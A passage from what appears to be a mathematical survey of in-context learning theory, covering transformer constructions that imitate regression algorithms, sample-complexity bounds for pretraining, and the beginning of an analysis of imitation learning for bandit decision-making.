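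The guarantee covers every prompt that meets these conditions, whatever task produced it. It doesn't cover badly conditioned prompts, so the statistical results also require such prompts to be rare and predictions to be clipped to a fixed range. Bai and colleagues show that when ridge regression is also the Bayes predictor, as with Gaussian weights and noise, about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ layers bring the average loss within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes predictor's, provided the prompt is long enough.

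### Other losses and the Lasso

Attention computes the gradient of squared error exactly. Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer, has a nonlinear gradient that the heads can only approximate with piecewise linear functions. The number of layers still grows like $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but the proof uses about $1/\varepsilon^2$ heads per layer.

Each layer makes a small error, and later layers build on it. Bai and colleagues show that for a convex loss these errors at most add up, because a gradient step with a suitable step size never moves two starting points further apart. After a hundred steps with an error of 0.0001 each, the result is at most 0.01 from the exact one. Without convexity, a step can magnify earlier errors. If each step enlarged them by 10%, the total error could reach almost 14. This is why Bai and colleagues' guarantee is much weaker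 for training a small neural network by gradient descent on the examples in the prompt than it is for convex losses.

The Lasso is for problems in which most inputs are irrelevant. It replaces the squared penalty of ridge regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. After each gradient step, the feed-forward layer moves every weight $w$ towards zero by a fixed amount $t$, stopping at zero. It can do this exactly by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(w-t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-w-t)$.

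The Lasso theorem assumes no lower bound on the eigenvalues, because some of them are zero when there are more inputs than examples. The loss is then flat in some directions, and the exponential guarantee no longer applies. The construction needs about $\beta B_w^2/\varepsilon$ layers to get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum of the Lasso objective. With $\beta = 1$ and $B_w = 2$, that is 401 layers for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 4,001 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. A sharper analysis shows that truly sparse problems need far fewer layers. If only $s$ of $d$ inputs matter, a number of layers equal to about $(1 + d/n)$ times the signal-to-noise ratio, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for an error proportional to $(s\log d)/n$. With 1,000 inputs of which five matter, $s\log d$ is only about 35.

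### Choosing an algorithm from the prompt

The best penalty for ridge regression depends on the noise, which may differ between tasks. A statistician would set some examples aside, fit the model to the rest with several penalties, and keep the fit that best predicts the held-out examples. Bai and colleagues build a transformer that does the same. Separate heads run $K$ ridge regressions in parallel on the training part of the prompt. Three more layers compute the $K$ validation losses and output a weighted average of the predictors whose losses are within a small margin $\gamma$ of the lowest. The network needs about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ layers and a number of heads proportional to $K$.

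If every validation loss is within 0.02 of the true loss, the selected predictor's true loss is at most $0.04 + \gamma$ above that of the best candidate. The published bound counts the 0.02 only once, but the argument requires counting it twice, because the validation loss may underestimate the selected predictor's true loss and overestimate the best candidate's.

One application is to tasks with $K$ possible noise levels. Unlike the Bayes predictor, the transformer never computes the posterior probability of each noise level, but its loss exceeds the Bayes predictor's by at most a constant times $(\log K/n)^{1/3}$. This bound shrinks slowly, since reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many examples. But it holds even when the number of inputs grows in proportion to $n$, in which case the Bayes predictor's own error does not vanish.

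A second mechanism tests the prompt before fitting a model. One attention layer with six heads can measure what share of the answers are 0 or 1. Later layers then use logistic regression if all the answers are 0 or 1, and least squares if they vary continuously.

### Fitting a curve around the query

All of these methods fit a formula with a fixed number of coefficients. For an unknown smooth function, Ching and colleagues target local polynomial regression, which fits a new polynomial around each query $x$. It weights the example with input $X_i$ by $K(u_i)$, where $u_i = (X_i - x)/h$ and $h$ is the window width. It then fits a polynomial in $u_i$ by weighted least squares. The polynomial's constant term is the prediction, because $u = 0$ at the query.

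Their Theorem 3.1 uses the width $h = n^{-1/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $\alpha$ is now the smoothness of the function, and polynomials of degree $p = \lceil\alpha\rceil$. The hand-built transformer works in three stages.

1. **Kernel weights.** The first block copies the query's input into the scratch space of its own row, using the marker that identifies the query. Attention in the second block sends that input to every other row, and the feed-forward steps compute $u_i$ and $(1 - \|u_i\|_1)_+$, where the subscript replaces negative values with zero. Weighted least squares is ordinary least squares after multiplying each row by the square root of its weight, so the authors chose the kernel $K(u) = (1-\|u\|_1)_+^2$, whose square root a ReLU layer computes exactly. This stage takes three blocks.
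2. **Polynomial terms.** Feed-forward layers multiply entries within each row to form the powers of $u_i$, and multiply these and the answer by the square root of the weight. ReLU layers cannot multiply exactly, but their error falls exponentially with depth, so about $\log n$ blocks bring it down to order $n^{-5}$.
3. **Gradient descent.** Every row stores the current coefficients, and each attention layer takes one gradient step on the weighted least-squares problem. After about $\log n$ steps, a final block copies the constant term into the answer column.

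Suppose there is one input, $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 1000$. Then $h = 0.1$ and the fit is a straight line. If the query is at 0.50, an example at 0.53 has $u = 0.3$ and a root weight of 0.7. Apart from a scaling factor common to all rows, stage two multiplies the example's terms $(1, 0.3)$ and its answer by 0.7, so the terms become $(0.7, 0.21)$.

The number of steps stays small because the condition number does not grow with $n$. Dividing distances by $h$ makes the examples in the window look much the same at every $n$, so except with very small probability, the eigenvalues of the weighted problem lie between $1/C_0$ and $C_0$ for a fixed constant $C_0$. The proof uses $4C_0^2\log n$ steps, which shrink the initial error by a factor of $n^2$. The initial error is at most of order $n$, so the remaining error is at most of order $1/n$. The errors from stage two add only about $\log n/n^3$. On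 the rare prompts with badly placed examples, clipping limits the error. The average loss is therefore within $C/n$ of the target's, and this gap is smaller than the target's own error.

Each block has a fixed size, so the transformer's total number of weights grows only like $\log n$. In the straight-line example, a block has about 6,600 weights, and the number of blocks less than doubles when the number of examples increases from a thousand to a million.

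Earlier constructions for the same problem grew much faster with the number of examples $n$. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024) expanded the unknown function in a fixed set of wavelets, which takes about $n^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$ parameters, or one for each cell of width $h$ in the input space. The fixed set has to cover every cell because the query could fall in any of them. With ten inputs, $\alpha = 1$ and a million examples, there are 100,000 cells. Ching and colleagues center the polynomial on the query, so their model fits only 11 coefficients here and uses the same weights for every query. Shen and colleagues (2025) also centered their estimate, a local average, on the query, but their construction used about $n$ parameters and covered only $\alpha \le 1$. A smaller model also needs fewer pretraining sequences.

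### Imitating the posterior mean directly

For many task distributions, nobody has a convenient algorithm for computing the Bayes predictor. Ma and colleagues treat the posterior mean as a function of the prompt and prove that transformers can approximate it. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any maximum context length, there is a softmax transformer with three blocks and one head whose average squared difference from the posterior mean is at most $\varepsilon$ at every context length up to the maximum. The functions in $\pi$ must be bounded, and the noise must have a bounded density. The rows and feed-forward layers must also be wide enough, but the theorem doesn't specify how wide.

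A finite list of $J$ tasks shows why the width matters. A feed-forward layer can compute, for each example, the log-probability of its answer under each task. Attention adds these up over the examples, and another feed-forward layer converts the $J$ totals into posterior probabilities and uses them to weight the tasks' predictions at the query. This network must be at least $J$ columns wide. Functions made of ten bumps, each pointing up or down, give 1,024 tasks, and a hundred bumps give about $10^{30}$. With a hundred bumps, a better network would treat each bump separately and keep only a hundred totals, but a general theorem can't show whether a given $\pi$ makes this kind of saving possible.

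The table compares the constructions. Here $\kappa$ is the condition number, and "order" leaves out constants.

| Target | Layers | Heads per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step on least squares | 1 | 1 | exact |
| Ridge regression | $2\kappa\log(B_xB_w/2\varepsilon)+1$ | 3 | prediction within $\varepsilon$ |
| Logistic regression | order $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | order $1/\varepsilon^2$ | prediction within $\varepsilon$ |
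| Lasso | $\beta B_w^2/\varepsilon+1$ | 2 | objective within $\varepsilon$ |
| Ridge with a choice of $K$ penalties | order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | order $K$ | weights within $\varepsilon$ of a mix of near-best fits |
| Local polynomial regression | order $\log n$ | 1 | average loss within $C/n$ |
| Posterior mean | 3 | 1 | any $\varepsilon$, at an unknown width |

Imitating a named algorithm gives an explicit transformer size, which is needed to calculate how much pretraining data is enough. The hand-built weights also don't depend on the distribution over functions, $\pi$, so the same transformer imitates local polynomial regression for every $\pi$ over functions of smoothness $\alpha$. A transformer that approximates the posterior mean does so for only one $\pi$.

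However, the guarantee is limited by the accuracy of the target algorithm. Local polynomial regression with a fixed $h$ is tuned to one value of $\alpha$, so on smoother functions it is less accurate than it would be with a better choice of $h$. The posterior mean under a mixture of smoothness levels adapts to each task, and Ma and colleagues prove that it attains the best rate at every level in the mixture. Their bound for shifted test tasks also relies on the posterior mean as the target. To obtain the missing transformer sizes, they suggest combining their theory with the approximation bounds of Wakayama and Suzuki. A transformer could also choose between several values of $h$ using a held-out split, which would keep the size explicit, but the validation step would add its own error.

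### Good weights exist, but training may not find them

These theorems all show that suitable weights exist. That is enough to bound the approximation error, because the best transformer in the class does at least as well as the hand-built one.

Trained networks probably don't work the way these constructions do. In a simulation by Ching and colleagues with three inputs, $\alpha = 3$ and at most 35 examples, the trained network had 12 blocks and predicted better than local polynomial regression. The first two stages of their construction take 88 blocks for the same problem. The proof also allows very large weights. In the straight-line example with functions bounded by 1, a single weight can be as large as about 200 million. A tighter proof might reduce both the number of blocks and the size of the weights.

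Akyürek and colleagues say that their layer counts are enough to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. Implementing and learning coincide in the simplest case, a single linear attention layer, since *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step minimizes the pretraining loss there. For deeper networks, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that training leads to a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent.

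## How does a finite amount of pretraining data enter the bound?

Good weights exist, but training must select a model from the class using only $M$ sequences. Under squared loss, a short proof shows that the resulting estimation error is roughly the logarithm of the class's covering number, divided by $M$.

### From training loss to fresh tasks

The proof measures every model against the Bayes predictor $f_B$, even when the target is some other algorithm. Suppose all answers and predictions lie between $-B$ and $B$. On one sequence, the excess loss of a model $f$ over $f_B$ is

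$$G_f = (Y-f)^2 - (Y-f_B)^2 = (f_B - f)(2Y - f - f_B).$$

The excess loss $G_f$ has mean $\mathcal E(f) = R(f) - R(f_B)$ and average $\hat{\mathcal E}(f)$ over the $M$ pretraining sequences. By the risk identity, $\mathcal E(f)$ is also the mean of $(f-f_B)^2$. The factor $2Y - f - f_B$ in $G_f$ is at most $4B$ in absolute value, so the mean of $G_f^2$ is at most $16B^2\,\mathcal E(f)$. The excess loss of a model close to $f_B$ is therefore small on average and varies little between sequences, which makes its mean easy to estimate.

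Bernstein's inequality bounds the fluctuations of an average of independent terms through their variance. For one fixed model, it gives with probability at least $1-e^{-u}$

$$\mathcal E(f) \le \hat{\mathcal E}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{32B^2\,\mathcal E(f)\,u}{M}} + \frac{16B^2u}{3M}.$$

The square root is at most $\tfrac12\mathcal E(f) + 16B^2u/M$. Moving the half to the left and doubling leaves

$$\mathcal E(f) \le 2\,\hat{\mathcal E}(f) + \frac{43B^2u}{M}.$$

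If the class has $\mathcal N$ models, replacing $u$ by $u + \log \mathcal N$ makes the inequality hold for all of them at once, including the one training produces. If the class is infinite, we let $\mathcal N$ be its covering number at distance $1/M$ and apply the same argument to the models in the cover. Replacing a model with the nearest one in the cover changes the two sides of the inequality by at most $12B/M$ in total.

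The empirical risk minimiser $\hat f$ has a training loss no higher than that of $f_0$, the best transformer in the class. Since $f_0$ does not depend on the data, its training loss is right on average. Putting this together, and allowing for training that ends within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the minimum, we get

$$\mathbb E\,R(\hat f) - R(f_B) \le 2\{R(f_0) - R(f_B)\} + \frac{43B^2(\log \mathcal N + 1) + 12B}{M} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} .$$

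With $B = 1$ and 10,000 sequences, the middle term is about 0.034 for a finite class of 1,000 models. It rises only to 0.064 for a class of a million models.

Because the first term has a factor of two, the bound tends to twice the best transformer's excess loss as $M$ grows. This shows that the trained model's excess loss has the same rate as the best transformer's, which is enough for a minimax theorem, but not that the trained model does as well. We could bring the factor closer to one, but only with a larger constant in front of $\log\mathcal N/M$.

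### What each assumption does

Bernstein's inequality requires independent terms, but sequences that share a task are not independent. Treating all the sequences from one task as a single observation and averaging their losses fixes this, and keeps the same bounds on size and variance. The 32 million sequences in the simulation by Ching and colleagues would then count as $M$ = 2 million observations.

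When the predictions and answers are bounded, no single sequence can dominate the average. Clipping bounds the predictions, but the answers depend on the noise, which Ching and colleagues assume lies between −1 and 1. With Gaussian noise, the largest of $M$ noise terms grows like $\sqrt{2\log M}$, which usually adds logarithmic factors to the bound.

Squared loss matters because it ties the variance of the excess loss to its mean, which absolute loss doesn't do in general. Suppose that every answer is +1 or −1, that +1 has probability 50.5%, and that the models are the constants between −1 and 1. Under absolute loss the best constant is +1, and training picks whichever answer is more common in the data. With 10,000 sequences it picks −1 about one time in six, which gives an excess loss of 0.02, so the average excess loss is about 0.003. Under squared loss training picks the average of the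 answers in the data, and the average excess loss is 0.0001.

For losses like this, the general guarantee is of order $\sqrt{\log\mathcal N/M}$. If $\log\mathcal N$ is 500 and we ignore constants, reaching an estimation error of 0.01 takes 50,000 sequences under squared loss and 5 million at the slower rate. Log loss behaves like squared loss as long as the model's probabilities are bounded away from zero.

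### Counting the transformers

To apply the bound to local polynomial regression, we need the covering number of the transformer class. Ching and colleagues' class has about $\log n$ blocks of fixed size, with weights no larger than a constant times $n^2$.

Suppose we change every weight by at most $\eta$. The output of one block then changes by at most a power of $n$ times $\eta$, and each later block can magnify the change by another power of $n$. Over $\log n$ blocks, the total magnification is at most $e^{c\log^2 n}$ for some constant $c$. To keep the predictions within $\delta$, it is enough to place the possible values of each weight $\delta e^{-c\log^2 n}$ apart. The logarithm of the number of values per weight is then of order $\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)$. With about $\log n$ weights,

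$$\log \mathcal N = O\big(\log^3 n + \log n\,\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

This calculation requires the numbers inside the network to stay below a power of $n$, and the published proof does not establish that. The class clips only the final prediction, not the values between layers, and linear attention is cubic in its input. In a scalar version, a layer with weight $w$ turns $z$ into $z + w^3z^3$. If $w = 10$ and $z$ starts at 1, three layers produce about $10^3$, $10^{12}$ and $10^{39}$. The exponent roughly triples with each layer, so after $\log n$ layers the exponent itself can be a power of $n$, and the covering bound fails.

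Clipping the intermediate values at a suitable power of $n$ fixes the argument. This should not affect the hand-built transformer, whose values stay below such a power except on rare prompts. *In-Context Estimation and Prediction for Parametric ODEs* (Ahmed and Yang, 2026) builds this kind of clipping into its transformer class for this purpose.

### How many sequences are enough?

Let $A$ be local polynomial regression, $f_{\text{TF}}$ the hand-built transformer that imitates it, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. Setting $\delta = 1/M$ and using the fact that no predictor's risk is below $\sigma^2$, Ching and colleagues obtain

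$$\mathbb E\,R(\hat f) - \sigma^2 \le 2\{R(f_{\text{TF}}) - R(A)\} + 2\{R(A) - \sigma^2\} + C\,\frac{\log^3 n + \log n\,\log M}{M} .$$

The first difference is at most $C/n$. The second is the target algorithm's own error, of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. The last term is no larger than this once

$$M \ge C\, n^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}\log^3(en),$$

and the trained transformer then attains the minimax rate $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. This is their Theorem 3.2. The condition amounts to dividing the log covering number by the error we are willing to accept.

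For $\alpha = d = 1$ and $n = 1000$, with all constants set to 1, the target error is 0.01 and the condition requires $100 \times 7.91^3$, or about 49,000 sequences. Ching and colleagues compare their condition with those of two earlier papers. *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners* (Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki, 2024) requires $n^{(2\alpha+2d)/(2\alpha+d)}\log n$ sequences, and *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) requires $n^{(6\alpha+d)/(2\alpha+d)}\log n$. The table shows the three conditions for $\alpha = 1$, again with constants set to 1.

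| | $d=1$, $n=1000$ | $d=1$, $n=10^6$ | $d=10$, $n=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target error | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Ching and colleagues | 49,000 | 33 million | 33,000 |
| Kim and colleagues | 69,000 | 1.4 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Shen and colleagues | 69 million | $1.4\times10^{15}$ | 1.4 billion |

The first two conditions are close at $n = 1000$, and below about 450 examples the older one is smaller, because $\log^3(en)$ outweighs the difference in powers. With ten inputs, the new condition requires surprisingly few sequences, because a million examples only bring the target error down to 0.1, and reaching that error doesn't require a precise imitation.

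The theorem tells us how $M$ must grow with $n$, but much less about how large $M$ must be, because the constants are unknown and probably enormous. These numbers therefore shouldn't guide a training budget. In the case with $n = 1000$ and functions bounded by 1, the construction has at least 89 blocks and nearly 590,000 weights, or twelve weights for each of the 49,000 sequences. The published formula gives a log covering number of about $2\times10^{10}$, so even with a leading constant of 1, the estimation term would need about two trillion sequences to reach 0.01.

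The choice of target algorithm also affects how much data pretraining needs. Ahmed and Yang want a transformer to recover the unknown parameters of a differential equation from noisy readings of its solution. Gradient descent can get stuck at the wrong parameter values, so their transformer tries a grid of candidates, then refines the best one. With ten values for each of four unknowns, the grid has 10,000 candidates. The number of weights in the basic construction grows with the square of the number of candidates, which is 100 million here, before counting the networks that approximate the equation's solution. Many of these weights are copies of each other. If the transformer class forces the copies to be equal, the grid contributes only about 40,000 distinct weights, and the covering number shrinks accordingly.

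### Training on every prefix

So far each sequence has contributed one prediction. In practice the model usually predicts every answer from the examples before it, and the training loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{nM}\sum_{m=1}^M\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big\{Y^{(m)}_{k+1} - f(D^{(m)}_k, X^{(m)}_{k+1})\big\}^2 .$$

The $nM$ terms in this loss are not independent, because all the terms from one sequence share a task and each example, after its answer is predicted, becomes part of every later prompt in that sequence. A cautious approach is to treat the average loss on each sequence as one observation. The earlier proof then still applies and gives the same $\log\mathcal N/M$ term, but the extra predictions per sequence do not tighten the bound.

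Wakayama and Suzuki do better for a simplified transformer with uniform attention. It converts each example into $q$ non-negative features that sum to one, averages these over the examples, and passes the average and the query to a second network. The average works like a histogram with $q$ soft-edged bins. They assume that moving an example by a distance $r$ in a prompt of $k$ examples changes the Bayes predictor's answer by at most $Lr^a/k$, for some $a$ between 0 and 1. Let $D = d+1$ be the number of coordinates in one example, counting its answer. Up to logarithmic factors, their Theorem 3.2 bounds the Bayes gap, averaged over all context lengths up to $n$, by a constant times

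$$q^{-2a/D} + \frac{q}{nM} + \frac1M .$$

The first term is the approximation error, which falls as the bins get finer. The second is the error from fitting $q$ features, which longer sequences do reduce. Given the task and the earlier examples, the noise in each new answer still has mean zero, so it averages out over all $nM$ predictions.

The bound includes the term $1/M$ because each of the $M$ sequences provides only one draw from $\pi$, however long it is. Suppose one type of task makes up a thousandth of $\pi$. With 1,000 sequences, there is a 37% chance that this type never appears in the pretraining data. The training loss then does not depend on how the model handles that type, and the model may be wrong about it at every context length. Making the 1,000 sequences ten times longer adds examples only of the tasks already present.

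Choosing $q$ to balance the first two terms gives $(nM)^{-2a/(D+2a)} + 1/M$. With one input and $a = 1$, this is $1/\sqrt{nM} + 1/M$. For 10,000 sequences of 100 examples, the sum is 0.0011, nearly all of it from the first term, so doubling $n$ helps about as much as doubling $M$. Once the sequences are longer than 10,000 examples, $1/M$ is the larger term, and lengthening them further barely reduces the sum. A law that depends on $n$ and $M$ jointly also fits their simulations much better than a law that depends on only one of them.

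Two features of the theorem limit its scope. The first is the smoothness condition, which limits the influence of any one of the $k$ examples to about $1/k$. That suits linear regression and similar families with a fixed number of coefficients. In local regression, however, only the examples near the query count. If 100 of 1,000 examples fall in the window, each of those 100 has an influence of about 1/100 rather than 1/1,000, so $L$ has to grow as the window narrows.

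The other problem is that the model averages its features without recording how many there were. Three heads in a row and nine heads in a row produce the same average, but under a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the Bayes predictor gives the next head probability 4/5 after three heads and 10/11 after nine. No model in the class can match both, however large $q$ is, and the published approximation term does not account for this. The problem disappears if the second network also receives the number of examples, or if all prompts have the same length.

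### Stability instead of smoothness

Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, handle the dependence between prefixes differently, by requiring the model to be stable. This means that replacing one of the $m$ examples in a prompt changes the model's expected loss by at most $K/m$. Most learning algorithms with good guarantees have this property. In ridge regression, for instance, one example among a thousand has little effect on the fit.

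Stability limits how much any one example can affect the training loss. An example enters the loss once as the answer to be predicted, and then shifts the loss at each later position $m$ by at most $K/m$. For a typical example, these shifts add up to about $K$, or $K/n$ after averaging over the sequence. Given the tasks, the $nM$ examples are independent, so their combined effect on the training loss is typically of order $(1+K)/\sqrt{nM}$. Covering the class multiplies this by roughly the square root of the log covering number. Li and colleagues state the resulting rate as $1/\sqrt{nM}$, which holds both for independent examples and for sequences whose examples follow a dynamical system.

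This rate applies to new examples from the same $M$ training tasks. For new tasks drawn from $\pi$, variation between tasks adds a further error, typically of order $1/\sqrt M$. With 10,000 sequences of 100 examples, the two rates are 0.001 and 0.01, so the error from moving to new tasks dominates. Li and colleagues treat this error separately. In their experiments, the loss on new tasks depended on the number and complexity of the tasks, and hardly at all on the size of the transformer. A covering bound implies some dependence on size, so it probably overstates how much error a larger network adds.

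Whether real transformers are stable enough is less clear. Li and colleagues prove that for a softmax transformer with $D_{\text{L}}$ layers and suitably normalised weights, replacing one example changes the prediction by at most

$$\frac{2}{2m-1}\big((1+\Gamma)e^{\Gamma}\big)^{D_{\text{L}}},$$

where $\Gamma$ limits how strongly attention can favour one example over another. They consider the exponential dependence on depth tolerable because typical transformers are not very deep, and mention models with 12 to 48 layers. But with $\Gamma = 1$ and 12 layers, the power is about 670 million, and the bound is trivial for prompts of fewer than 300 million examples. With $\Gamma = 0.1$ it is only 10, and replacing one example out of 100 changes the prediction by at most about 0.1. In that case, though, no example can receive more than about 1.1 times the attention of another, which is close to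 the uniform attention of Wakayama and Suzuki.

Li and colleagues also show that stability can fail when $\Gamma$ grows like the logarithm of the prompt length, so a tighter proof would not much reduce the dependence on $\Gamma$. A transformer that picks out the few examples near the query may need attention that strong. But when they measured the sensitivity of trained GPT-2-style models, it fell as prompts got longer, so trained networks may be more stable than the theorem guarantees.

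### Log loss and PAC-Bayes

Language models minimise log loss, and their data are not independent pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, allow for both. In their model a hidden concept $z$, drawn from a prior, governs a chain of hidden states, and each answer depends on the current state, the input and some noise. The hidden Markov models that Xie and colleagues used are a special case. For a perfectly pretrained model, they prove that

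$$P(Y \mid D_n, X) = \int P(Y \mid X, D_n, z)\,P(z \mid D_n)\,dz .$$

This is Bayesian model averaging, the same posterior predictive as before but for dependent data, and it holds for any architecture. The $\log(1/p)$ bound on total excess log loss also applies, so the average excess over $n$ predictions is at most $\log(1/p)/n$.

For a model trained on finite data, Zhang and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound, which replaces the covering number with a distance between two distributions over weights. We fix a reference distribution $P_0$ before seeing any data. After training we replace the single trained network by a small cloud of networks around it, with distribution $Q$. In the textbook version for bounded losses, the average loss of the cloud on fresh sequences exceeds its training loss by at most about

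$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0) + \log(M/\epsilon)}{2M}},$$

except with probability of order $\epsilon$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence takes over the role of $\log\mathcal N$. Suppose there are $p_w$ weights, $P_0$ is uniform on a cube with sides of length 2, and $Q$ is uniform on a cube with sides of 0.02 around the trained weights. Then the divergence is $p_w\log 100$, exactly the logarithm of the number of small cubes that fit into the large one. PAC-Bayes improves on counting when the training loss is flat around the solution, because a larger cloud then fits the data equally well and has a smaller divergence.

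Zhang and colleagues bound the pretraining error, measured in total variation, by an approximation error that falls exponentially with depth and a generalisation error that falls with the number of pretraining tokens, though more slowly than one over that number. They then show that the average in-context error is of order $1/n$ plus the pretraining error, where $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt. Only the $1/n$ part shrinks as the prompt gets longer. For a concept with prior probability $10^{-6}$ and a pretraining error of 0.05 nats per prediction, the two parts are equal at 276 examples, and with more examples most of the error comes from pretraining.

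A model that gives probability zero to an answer that occurs once in a thousand cases can be within 0.001 of the truth in total variation, but its expected log loss is infinite. If the model gives every answer a probability of at least $c$, a total variation error of $v$ adds at most $2v^2/c$ nats to the expected log loss. For $v = 0.01$, this bound is 0.02 nats when $c = 0.01$, but 200 nats when $c$ is one in a million, and probabilities that small are normal with a large vocabulary.

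### Pretraining on long prompts, testing on short ones

All of these bounds use the same $n$ for the longest prompt in pretraining and at test time, but a deployed model usually gets far fewer examples than its context could hold. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, instead use $n$ examples per task in pretraining and $k \le n$ at test time. They cover both causal models such as GPT, which predict each answer from the examples before it, and masked models such as BERT, which predict it from all the others.

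Their proof treats a prompt as a distribution that puts equal weight on each example. They assume that the loss and every model in the class are Lipschitz, so that moving the examples slightly changes the prediction only slightly. Since $M$ sampled tasks lie close to $\pi$ as a whole, and the examples from each task lie close to that task's distribution, no Lipschitz model can have very different losses on the sample and on the population. With a single number as the answer, the excess loss over the best model in the class for $k$-example prompts is at most a constant times

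$$M^{-1/s} + n^{-1/(d+1)} + k^{-1/(d+1)} + n^{-1},$$

where $s > 2$ is roughly the number of parameters that distinguish one task from another. Causal and masked training have the same bound.

The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound, although it can affect the constant. The bound's generality makes its rates very slow. In the experiment by Garg and colleagues, $s = 20$ and $M$ = 32 million, so the first term would be 0.42 if the constant were 1, even though the trained model came close to least squares.

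The bound also suggests how to divide a fixed budget of examples between tasks and sequence length. Balancing the first two terms sets the number of tasks to the budget raised to the power $s/(s+d+1)$. With two inputs, $s = 3$ and a million examples, this means 1,000 tasks with 1,000 examples each. If the tasks are more varied and $s = 6$, it means 10,000 tasks with 100 examples each. In contrast, Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the Bayes gap never gets worse when a fixed product $nM$ is divided into more, shorter sequences, although the model then trains only on short prompts. Both are upper bounds, so neither establishes the best split.

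The term in $k$ is an upper limit on the extra loss from training at one prompt length and testing at another. It arises because the proof compares every prompt with an infinitely long one. Liu and colleagues describe it as an error at test time that a larger pretraining budget cannot remove. That would be true of the posterior variance, but the best model for $k$-example prompts also sees only $k$ examples, so comparing against it already allows for the uncertainty they leave. Suppose we pretrained a masked model with exactly $k$ examples in each prompt, and the class contained the Bayes predictor for that length. By the covering argument, its excess loss would fall to zero as $M$ grew, while the term in $k$ would stay the same.

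## How does a small imitation error become a guarantee about decisions?

A mistake by a model that only makes predictions affects one answer and doesn't change the next example. But a model that chooses actions also influences what it observes next, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that the pretraining data never covered.

Suppose an agent walks along a ledge for 200 steps and earns one point per step, but a wrong step ends the walk. An imitator makes a wrong step with probability 0.1% each time. It would lose 0.2 points on average over 200 separate prediction problems, but it loses 18.8 on the ledge because a wrong step also loses every later point. It loses 70.5 on a ledge of 400 steps, nearly four times as much.

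Much of the theory concerns bandit problems, where imitation errors do less harm. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner picks one of $A$ actions and receives a noisy reward whose average it doesn't know. (The letter $A$ now stands for the number of actions.) Its regret is how much less reward it earns than it would by always taking the best action. Picking at random gives regret proportional to $T$, while good algorithms reduce it to about $\sqrt T$.

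Mistakes in a bandit problem can still be permanent. Suppose one action is known to earn a point half the time, and another earns a point with an unknown probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the second action fails on the first try, its estimated probability drops to 1/3, so a greedy learner never tries it again and never collects the data that would correct a mistake. The second action was the better one in a quarter of these cases. Averaged over all cases where the first try fails, the greedy learner loses about 8 points in 200 rounds.

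### Learning from labelled histories

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, extend the theory of in-context learning to such problems. To generate their pretraining data, a context algorithm plays $T$ rounds of a task drawn from $\pi$, producing a history of states, actions and rewards. An expert then labels every round with an action. The expert may use information the transformer will not have, such as later rounds or the task itself. The transformer learns from $M$ such labeled histories, by maximum likelihood, to predict each label from what came before it.

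Write $h_t$ for the history before round $t$, together with the current state, and $q(a \mid h_t)$ for the probability that an algorithm chooses action $a$. Maximum likelihood is the same as minimising log loss, so the best possible model outputs the expert's average behaviour given the history:

$$q_\star(a \mid h_t) = \mathbb E\big[\text{expert's probability of } a \,\big|\, h_t\big].$$

This average, $q_\star$, is the target algorithm. It can differ a great deal from the expert, because it uses only the history.

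### From imitation error to lost reward

Theorem 6 of Lin and colleagues bounds the difference in total reward between the trained model $\hat q$ and $q_\star$. The proof first measures the imitation error on the histories in the pretraining data, then on the histories that $q_\star$ would produce, and finally converts this error into a difference in reward.

The measure of error is the Hellinger distance $D_t$, defined by

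$$D_t^2 = \sum_a \Big(\sqrt{\hat q(a\mid h_t)} - \sqrt{q_\star(a\mid h_t)}\Big)^2 .$$

If the target chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 and the model with 0.6 and 0.4, then $D_t = 0.101$. The total variation distance, 0.1, is never larger than $D_t$. Unlike log loss, the Hellinger distance stays finite when the model gives an action probability zero. Let $\mathcal N$ be the covering number of the class, which now measures closeness in log-probabilities, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ be the realizability error, the approximation error of the best transformer in the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

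$$\mathbb E_0 \sum_{t=1}^T D_t^2 \le cT\left(\frac{\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{M} + \varepsilon_{\text{real}}\right),$$

where $\mathbb E_0$ averages over histories from the context algorithm $q_0$ and $c$ is a constant. The factor $T$ appears because the labels within one history can depend on each other. If the expert always names the best action of a bandit, for example, all $T$ labels are the same. The proof therefore treats each round as a separate learning problem with $M$ observations and adds up the errors.

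At test time the histories no longer come from $q_0$. To move to histories from $q_\star$, we weight each pretraining history by how much more often $q_\star$ would have produced it. The rewards and states have the same probabilities under both algorithms, so only the actions matter, and the weight is

$$W_t = \prod_{s<t} \frac{q_\star(a_s\mid h_s)}{q_0(a_s \mid h_s)} .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

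$$\mathbb E_\star[D_t] = \mathbb E_0[W_t D_t] \le \sqrt{\mathbb E_0[W_t^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_0[D_t^2]} .$$

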